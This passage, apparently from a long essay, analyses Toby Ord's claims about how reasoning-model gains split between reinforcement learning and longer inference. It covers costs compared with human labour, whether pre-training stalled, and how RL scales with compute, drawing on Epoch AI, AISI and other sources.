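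In a separate exchange, another commenter argued that people will pay more for a model that can do longer, more complex tasks because it is worth more to them. Ord thought this would be hard to achieve. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. If the next big improvement required a thousand times as much inference per question, they would have to pay about $1,000 a day, and Ord thought $10 was near the limit for most people. He found it more plausible that some businesses would pay a hundred times as much for uses such as coding, but he was sceptical of that too.

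Both could be right, because they were describing different purchases. Ord's consumer asks the same questions as before and gets somewhat better answers, while a business that gives AI a day's engineering work gets something it would otherwise pay $960 for. The value argument is much stronger for the business. It also means that cost per token is a poor measure of whether AI is worth buying, and Estrada (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Friar now tells other finance chiefs to judge AI by the work it completes. Her advice is right for this kind of customer, although she has a product to sell.

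### Where the two sides part

Five disagreements remain, and a person can side with Ord on some and with his critics on others, as the research group Epoch AI does in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

- Ord credits most of the early gain from reasoning models to longer thinking, while Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that could do larger tasks at the same relative cost. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL opens up new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, but adds that harder tasks often need more steps anyway.

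- They also differ over how much RL improves with more compute. Ord's preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI considers the data behind that figure thin and thinks RL methods have probably improved since. Amodei's claim that RL scales like pre-training concerns the shape of the curve, and doesn't settle how steep it is.

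- Greenblatt's constant cost ratio depends on better models staying reliable over longer tasks. Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, modelled what happens if an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed addition to the task. Suppose it halves every hour and each attempt costs 3% of the human price. An eight-hour task then takes 256 attempts on average and costs nearly eight times as much as a person. The agent is cheaper than a person only for tasks of up to about five hours. Cutting prices tenfold raises this limit to a little over eight hours, whereas doubling the time it takes for success to halve raises it to ten. How success really falls with length therefore matters a great deal for cost.

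- Both sides accept the comparison with human labour as a test, but they get different answers from METR's data. Ord finds that the cost per hour of human work is rising and that some models are already close to the human price. His critics find low ratios with no upward trend.

- Finally, Ord stresses that each use of a reasoning model has to be paid for again, however many customers share the cost of training. Epoch AI accepts this but expects the burden to be temporary, since the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. Someone who can wait a year may hardly notice the cost, while someone who always needs the best model will keep paying for it.

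## Whether recent gains came from better training or longer thinking

A model trained with RL usually writes much more before it answers than the model it replaces. When its score goes up, the training may have made it better at each step, or the model may be taking more steps. Only the extra steps add to the cost of each answer. In October 2025, Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement came from each.

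### Ord's calculation

The calculation needs a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. Ord used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed it was built from the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Epoch AI had already run both models on three benchmarks and counted the tokens they wrote: MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (problems in the style of a harder mathematics contest).

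Ord first plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores on each benchmark against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic axis for the tokens. The model has several scores per benchmark because users can set how long it thinks, and these scores lay close to a straight line. He then read off the line's height at the number of tokens the older model had used, which estimates how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if its answers were as short as the older model's. The older model scored slightly below the line, and Ord called this gap the RL boost. He attributed the rest of the improvement, from that point on the line up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to inference scaling.

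On MATH level 5, Sonnet 3.7's best score was 34 percentage points higher than the older model's. At equal answer length the gap was 6 points, so inference scaling accounts for the other 28, or 82% of the gain. Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens to get those 28 points, an average of about 19 points for each tenfold increase. A customer who wants answers no longer than before gets 6 of the 34 points. Paying for ten times as many tokens brings the gain to about 25 points, and the last 9 require tripling the tokens again.

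| Benchmark | RL boost | Inference scaling | Share from inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The Mock AIME result is the least reliable of the three. A straight-line fit is misleading when scores are close to 0% or 100%, and Ord accepts that this explains part of the extreme ratio. He also tried S-shaped curves, but the RL boost was still much smaller than the gain from inference with every curve he used.

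### Why Epoch AI credited training with half

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had compared the same two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. To estimate how much more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one, they fitted a curve to the scores of models from the same family and read off the compute that corresponded to each Sonnet 3.7 score. Their central estimate was about ten times, with results ranging from one to a hundred times. They found a similar figure, about nine times, when they compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond.

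To separate the two causes, Ho and Berg looked at Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off. They attributed its gain over the older model in that mode to training and the rest to longer thinking. These gains multiply, so if the two causes contribute equally to a tenfold gain, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

But Sonnet 3.7 still reasons in its visible answer when extended thinking is off, and it wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty and credited the gains from those extra tokens to training, whereas Ord credited them to inference. Judging by the slope of Ord's MATH line, twice as many tokens are worth roughly 6 points and three times as many roughly 9. Adding those to the RL boost of 6 raises training's share of the 34 points from 18% to between 34% and 44%.

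Most of the disagreement, at least on MATH, comes from how the two analyses treat the extra tokens in the ordinary answer. Ord's treatment is better for estimating costs, because a token costs the same to produce whether or not the company labels it as thinking. The rest probably comes from the units they use. On an S-shaped curve, a percentage point near the top or bottom corresponds to a larger increase in compute than a point in the middle, so equal gains in score can count for different amounts in Epoch AI's measure.

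Ho and Berg described their estimates as highly uncertain. They had few models to compare, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data. In their wider survey, they also found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Ord's three benchmarks are all in maths and science, where reasoning helps most, so his percentages shouldn't be applied to AI work in general.

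### Training that makes longer thinking useful

Both analyses depend on a guess about which model Anthropic started from. The company described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Sonnet 3.5, which makes the guess plausible but doesn't rule out other improvements. Ord argues that any such improvements would only strengthen his conclusion, since they would explain part of the small gap he credits to RL. That is correct for the gap at equal length, but a better starting model might also make better use of long answers. In that case, some of the 28 points he credits to inference would come from pre-training.

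Sonnet 3.7 was also an unusually wordy model to choose. Epoch AI notes in its reply to Ord that Anthropic made the reasoning of the next version, Sonnet 4, substantially more concise. Some of the thirtyfold increase in tokens may therefore have been unnecessary.

The harder problem is dividing the credit when neither change would have achieved much without the other. If Anthropic had told the older model to write thirty times as much, it would have gained little, because it had not learned to use the space. Ord adds the training first and the tokens second, which credits the tokens with everything the two achieve together. In that order, training contributes 6 of the 34 points and inference 28. Suppose instead that the tokens came first and the older model gained 8 points, an invented figure. Training would then contribute the remaining 26. Averaging the two orders would give 16 points for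 training and 18 for inference, which is close to an even split.

Ord couldn't do this calculation because he had only one data point for the older model. His order is still the right one for the question he cares about most, which is how much of the improvement a customer would keep without paying for longer answers. On MATH, that is 6 of the 34 points. But this figure is a poor guide to what caused the improvement, because the longer answers would have helped much less without the training.

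### Newer models gain more from a larger budget

Ord thought it would be even more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, whose slopes on the ARC-AGI leaderboard had usually stayed the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since compared generations on other tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do.

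On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. These horizons are for an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster at the larger limit. AISI had seen a similar pattern in earlier hacking tests, in which older models gained less from larger budgets.

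The supporting paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers more fields, with up to 12 models tested on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, which consists of very difficult mathematics problems, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. The two oldest models tested on it, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. But the sample contained only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

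Ord measured the RL boost at the older model's short answer length. AISI found that the gap between older and newer models widens as the budget grows, so comparing them at short lengths makes the improvement in the model look as small as possible. The finding also supports Ord's view that capability increasingly depends on how much compute someone buys for each task, because customers who buy only short answers will miss much of what the newer models can do.

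AISI's comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from RL, because the models it tested also differ in pre-training and in other ways. Ord had warned that comparing public releases would have this problem. The tests may also overstate what ordinary users would gain. In the hacking tests and in half of the main experiment, the software reported whether each submission was correct, and the model could try again if it wasn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

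METR's quoted finding that newer models gain mainly in reach and reliability comes from a task-by-task analysis of six benchmarks by McFadyen and colleagues. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six and solved them more reliably on five, but they used fewer tokens on only four. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

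AISI's other main finding supports Redwood Research's objection that some of the extra compute goes to larger tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. On its fitted curves, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

### Whether pre-training stalled

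Ord's calculation covers only progress made after pre-training, because he thought pre-training had stopped being a major source of gains. There was a good deal of evidence for this in 2025. The press had reported in autumn 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough from larger training runs, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude model. GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor.

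GPT-4.5 may have disappointed people because they expected too much from the increase in compute. It used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, whereas by Ord's figures each of the two previous generations used about 70 times as much as the one before. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is only a little more than half a generation. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* compared GPT-4.5 with a trend drawn from Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. This is evidence that the returns to pre-training have not collapsed, but it is not conclusive because it compares only one model with another company's trend.

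The smaller training run for GPT-5 also has an economic explanation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a company could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had little time to apply the new methods to a larger model.

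OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have continued the old trend, would have occupied about half of them for three months. Transformer concluded that companies had paused pre-training growth rather than abandoned it, and Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next major model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

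In November 2026, OpenAI released measurements that test part of this prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives internal figures on how well 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text before any post-training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. All the models were tested on the same body of code from OpenAI's own software, which the company kept out of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is the same as the test loss in the scaling laws.

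*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because loss is a logarithm, the slower rate means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year, while the faster rate means that it rises by about 17% a year. Nine months at the faster rate reduce the loss by about 0.12, more than it fell in the whole previous period. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pre-training has kept improving, even while RL received most of the attention.

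The figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs. OpenAI plotted the loss against each model's date, and Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. A company can also reduce its loss with better data or methods, and training on more code could help especially, because the test text is code.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate these improvements by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute in the run that You had in mind, so the balance may differ at the frontier. Still, the result shows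 that pre-training can improve a great deal without more compute.

Some evidence suggests that training runs grew again in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, with about 10^27 FLOP. You had not expected a pre-training run of that size until 2027. Greenblatt called his figure speculation based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and it may include RL as well as pre-training. Leaked information also placed Mythos in a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited the model of the same name to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but did not give its size or training compute.

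A run of 10^27 FLOP would put Anthropic roughly back on the long-term trend in training compute. Ord was right that growth at the frontier had slowed, and a developer in 2025 could reasonably have preferred RL to a larger model. But he was wrong to write that the trend "came to an end". His breakdown of Sonnet 3.7 is a poor guide to the gains of 2026 because it leaves out a source of improvement that has since become important again.

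### Reasoning without written working

Pre-training could also reduce how much thinking a model has to write down. A model can do some reasoning within the single pass through the network that produces each token. If it can do more in each pass, it may need a shorter chain of thought, or none for an easy problem. Epoch AI reports that this ability appears to be growing exponentially, and RL doesn't seem to drive the trend. If the improvement requires larger models, each token will cost more to produce.

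Fewer tokens can therefore mean a cheaper answer, a larger model or some of both. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell by almost nine-tenths, but the total cost fell by only about two-thirds because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) claims that the trend has continued, with both models giving better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If so, the thirtyfold increase that Ord found in Sonnet 3.7 was partly specific to early reasoning models. But longer tasks increase token use, and some tasks on AISI's hacking benchmark still required as many as 50 million tokens.

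## How much reinforcement learning improves with more computing power

The first reasoning models needed little RL compared with the pre-training they started from. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with 100,000 hours of RL on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. Because the share was so small, a company could hope to multiply its RL many times over and see a similar gain each time. Ord argues that a tenfold increase in RL brings only about half the gain of a tenfold increase in thinking time, and that companies have nearly run out of increases that add little to the total cost of training.

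### Half the slope, twice the orders of magnitude

Ord bases his estimate on two charts in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used for each answer (inference). Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Ord reads the inference line as rising from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The RL line rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase.

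Ord treats the score as rising half as fast with each tenfold increase in RL compute as with each tenfold increase in inference compute. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, so it should take 10,000 times as much RL compute. More generally, matching the improvement from thinking F times as long takes about F² times as much RL compute. Ten times as much RL compute therefore gives about the same improvement as thinking three times as long.

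The squaring also magnifies small errors in reading the charts. If the RL line rises 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15, the 60-point climb takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4,300, so the estimate is best read as "thousands".

Ord checked the slope for o1 against a chart from OpenAI's o3 launch video, which shows scores on another version of AIME over the training of o1 and o3. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude, three during o1's training and one during o3's. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times the compute, so the slope seems to have held beyond o1.

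Ord also compared models at different answer lengths. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it, as the rule predicts. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. This GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL went into GPT-5. Ord says the result would fit another tenfold increase, but it would also fit a smaller increase combined with better methods or a better pre-trained model. He knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark, so his direct measurements of the slope all come from one company and one exam.

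### From ten thousand to a million

To compare RL with pre-training, Ord also needed to know how much inference it takes to match a given increase in training compute. He used estimates from Andy Jones, who studied programs that play board games, and from Epoch AI. Both estimated that it takes about 1,000 times the inference to match 100 times the training compute, and 100 is also Ord's round figure for the increase in training compute from one GPT generation to the next. RL compute has to grow by the square of the increase in inference it matches, so on these estimates a company would need a million times as much RL compute for a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

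The millionfold figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because it multiplies two uncertain exponents and one of the sources for the exchange rate between pre-training and inference is about board games. Matching a P-fold increase in pre-training takes P^1.5 times the inference or P^3 times the RL. A reader of the essay guessed that the final exponent would turn out to be between 1.5 and 2, in which case a GPT-level gain would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL. Ord wrote 100,000 in one of his replies. At the fourfold annual growth in training compute of recent years, a thousandfold increase takes five years and a millionfold increase takes ten, so the exponent matters a great deal for planning.

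Even on Ord's figures, RL can be worth paying for. A GPT-level gain takes two orders of magnitude more compute for pre-training, three for inference or six for RL, so a tenfold increase gives a half, a third or a sixth of that gain. If the gains add up and each rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the benefit of the next dollar spent on any of the three is proportional to its gain per tenfold increase divided by what the company already spends on it. The best budget makes those benefits equal, so it divides spending between pre-training, inference and RL in the ratio 3:2:1.

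That is the ratio Ord suggested in February 2026. It stays the same as the budget grows, so RL would keep a sixth of the total. He had earlier said that RL could easily become "an ever-smaller fraction" of compute, but that doesn't follow on these assumptions. On the same assumptions, a tenfold increase in all three together would produce a half plus a third plus a sixth of a GPT-level gain, which adds up to a full one. Nobody has shown that the gains add up this way, but RL's poor returns look less alarming when a company isn't relying on RL alone.

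### Why RL was cheap at first

RL initially used so little compute that companies could multiply it many times with a barely noticeable increase in cost. The table shows how total training compute changes as RL compute grows tenfold at each step.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
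| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord illustrates the move from o1 to o3 with a tenfold increase in RL compute, which raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. For about 9% more training compute, OpenAI got an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer, tripling the cost of serving its customers. But once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten.

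Ord cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an example of a company reaching that point. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and a chart in the launch video showed about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

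Ord calculated that another millionfold increase in RL compute would require xAI to replace every GPU in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and that the training run would use five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that more RL compute could not feasibly deliver even one more GPT-level gain.

The cheap period may end sooner than a count of operations suggests. During RL, chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. In its work on companies' research spending, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed and pre-training 15–35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL operation takes about twice as much chip time as a pre-training operation. A company that uses the same number of FLOP for each is therefore already spending about twice as much on RL as on pre-training.

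xAI's announcement also contains evidence against assuming fixed returns. The company said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. If that improvement came on top of the tenfold increase in compute, the effective increase was about sixtyfold, and xAI paid for only ten of it.

Ord softened his conclusion within a month. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL. The November version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. The October essay ended by saying we may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, while the November version says we may be losing it. He told a reader that the original sentence came across "a bit stronger than I intended".

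### One bit per attempt

A month before he measured the slopes, Ord gave a theoretical reason to expect little from RL. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much a model can learn from each token it produces in training. It measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

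In pre-training, the model predicts a token and then gets the correct one. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. About 11 bits are left to learn once the model accounts for how common each token is, and about 3 once it also uses the preceding text. Ord checked the 3-bit figure against GPT-4's size. Its parameters can hold roughly 3 × 10^13 bits, and OpenAI trained it on about 10^13 tokens, which leaves room for about 3 bits per token.

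In RL on tasks with checkable answers, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback, and the feedback may be only "right" or "wrong". DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and a later version used 23,000. One bit of feedback for 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. Agents get even less information per token. METR let o3 use up to 16 million tokens on each of its software tasks, and Ord guesses that about a million of those were output. If so, training on such tasks gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training gives 3 bits per token, which is 30,000 times more than the maths problems and 3 million times more than the long agent tasks.

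The limit of one bit applies when the model succeeds half the time. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an unlikely outcome is more informative than an expected one. Averaged over success and failure, an attempt gives

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

where p is the chance of success. At 50%, either result gives exactly one bit. At 90%, a success gives only 0.15 bits. A failure gives 3.3 bits but happens one time in ten, so the average is 0.47. At 99% the average falls to 0.08. This makes reliability expensive to train, because a model that has to succeed 99% of the time must practise on tasks it nearly always gets right.

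A similar effect appears in practical RL methods. Khatri and colleagues used one in which the model tries each problem 16 times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. They found that leaving such problems out of the calculation raised the score that training could eventually reach, as did permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

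Ord grants that this argument may carry "a lot less weight" than it first seems to. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may fall well short of them in either kind of training. If a developer gives partial credit, a reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful, while much of the information in pre-training data is the exact wording of hasty internet comments.

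A reader of the October essay went further than Ord on that last point. By this measure, RL might account for a millionth of the information in o3, yet o3 was far better than GPT-4o at the things people wanted it for.

### Why a fixed handicap does not flatten the curve

Ord wrote that the poor slope in OpenAI's charts "fits with" this shortage of information. The same reader who guessed at a lower exponent pointed out that the two have different shapes. Suppose RL needs k times as much compute as pre-training for any given result. On a logarithmic axis,

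score = A + B log(C/k) = (A − B log k) + B log C

The handicap k lowers the whole line but leaves its slope, B, unchanged. Even if k is 10,000, a tenfold increase in compute still adds the same number of points. The line flattens only if the handicap grows as training goes on.

The compute needed for each round of training could grow because the model's answers get longer. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows answers lengthening roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 rounds. If length grows in proportion to the number of rounds, ten times as many rounds take 100 times the compute. A tenfold increase in compute then raises the score half as much as a tenfold increase in rounds.

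Ord accepted the correction and worked out this halving in his replies, though he said the calculation rested on some "biggish assumptions". The halving would explain an RL slope half as steep as that of pre-training, but he estimates that the slope is only a third as steep. Developers might counter the effect by limiting how long the answers grow.

Developers may not need to train on very long attempts. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) describes models that keep improving when given more compute per task than they used in training, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". If training on attempts of 20,000 tokens prepares a model to work usefully for two million, the developer doesn't have to generate a million tokens for each bit of information the model learns. Tillman thinks this ability is recent and that companies are still learning to produce it.

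A shortage of good training tasks may also explain the shallow slope. While RL was cheap, companies could add compute more easily than they could write new tasks, and a model trained too long on the same tasks learns things that don't help elsewhere. The reader expected companies to invest more in tasks as compute became the larger expense, which should bring the slope of RL closer to that of pre-training.

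### How much depends on the training method

In February 2026, Epoch AI made the main published objection to the 10,000-fold estimate, which was that Ord had read slopes off a few points on axes without numbers. Ord had already addressed part of this in his November paper by reproducing another version of the o1 charts, on which OpenAI marked the relative amounts of compute. Those marks confirm the factor of 100. There are still only a few points, and outsiders still don't know what else changed during training.

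Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the method. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was such a small part of the cost that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then. Ord gave Epoch AI comments on its article, but he doesn't seem to have published a reply.

Its main example is the study by Khatri and colleagues, who work at Meta and several universities. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of doing RL, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. They kept back 1,000 problems for testing and fitted each method's results to an S-shaped curve:

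R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems solved after C hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. M is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Methods differed in both the ceiling on performance and how steeply performance rose towards it. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Many other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The researchers combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted performance in the second half.

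Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Ord's estimate depends on RL having half the slope of inference, so an improvement of that size at OpenAI would have removed the gap. Epoch AI adds that the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

The same curves also support Ord in one respect. In some of the tests, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, the formula implies that a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only four times the compute, and that another tenfold increase adds almost all of the remaining 20%. This climb is much steeper than OpenAI's, but further training then adds very little, so a developer that wants more improvement has to raise the ceiling.

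In the study, longer answers and larger batches of problems raised the performance ceiling, but a larger model helped most clearly. Meta's Llama 4 Scout beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. The gain from RL therefore depends on the pre-trained model, so a single exchange rate between RL and pre-training can't describe it. If pre-training has improved as much in 2026 as OpenAI's figures suggest, each hour of RL should also be achieving more.

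Ceilings also complicate the exchange rate between RL and inference. One reader asked Ord whether an early version of Grok 4, with a ten-thousandth of the RL, could match the finished model by thinking 100 times as long. Ord didn't answer directly, but repeated that most of RL's benefit depends on longer thinking, which customers have to pay for. That reply defends his view of costs but leaves the comparison undefined for tasks the earlier model could never do. Epoch AI believes many of METR's tasks are of this kind. For tasks both models can do, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper choice, and thinks he may understate its returns because he mostly leaves out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

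### RL spending in 2026

Companies continued to increase RL after Ord wrote. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that more RL compute was producing major gains and that the leading companies were "laser focused" on scaling it. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that it had increased RL twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute for RL than had been used to pre-train the underlying model.

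The cost of RL is affecting researchers outside the large companies. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, Lambert (2026) said that the resources needed for complete, frontier-level post-training were rapidly putting it out of reach, much as happened with pre-training at the start of 2023. We would expect this from Ord's cost argument once RL is no longer a small part of the cost of training.

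Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that he clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post added that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more.

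This limits how much RL those models can have had. Ord put the pre-training of 2025's models at about 10^25 FLOP. If Anthropic used that much for one of these models, its RL used at most nine times as much, less than one order of magnitude beyond the point where the two are equal. Ord had expected this much growth to be affordable. But his estimate of what it would achieve assumed that performance would keep rising with RL compute at the rates seen in 2024 and early 2025, and if McCandlish is right, better methods have since produced much of the improvement.

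Other Anthropic data show how far a model can improve after pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's record of pre-training loss, a measure that RL doesn't affect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the figures. Claude Sonnet 3.5, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Sonnet 3.7 had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149.

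Some of those extra points come from longer thinking, since Sonnet 3.7 and o3 are reasoning models. Anthropic also obtained the scores under differing test settings. The near-equal losses fit Ord's assumption that Sonnet 3.7 was built on the same pre-trained model as its predecessor. These figures can't establish how quickly performance improves with RL compute, because neither company has published how much RL compute went into each model. Pachocki maintains that methods applied after pre-training are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that pre-training created. The figures are compatible with that view, but they show that harnessing can raise scores substantially.

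### Depth without breadth

Ord's information argument left him to explain why RL had worked so well. His best guess is that RL teaches a narrow set of skills in great depth, and that the shortage of information limits their breadth. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems as an example. They became far better than people at Go and many Atari games, but the Go system couldn't play even noughts and crosses, and training on one Atari game usually made a system worse at learning another.

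Pre-training, by contrast, improved models across many subjects at once. A developer that wanted a model to be better at programming also got one that knew more about fashion and the Ming dynasty, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. If he is right, a higher score on a benchmark that companies train for will be weaker evidence than it used to be that a model has improved at other things.

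The o1 announcement allows a rough test of how broad the gains were. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The last column below gives the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 eliminated.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 87% |
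| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
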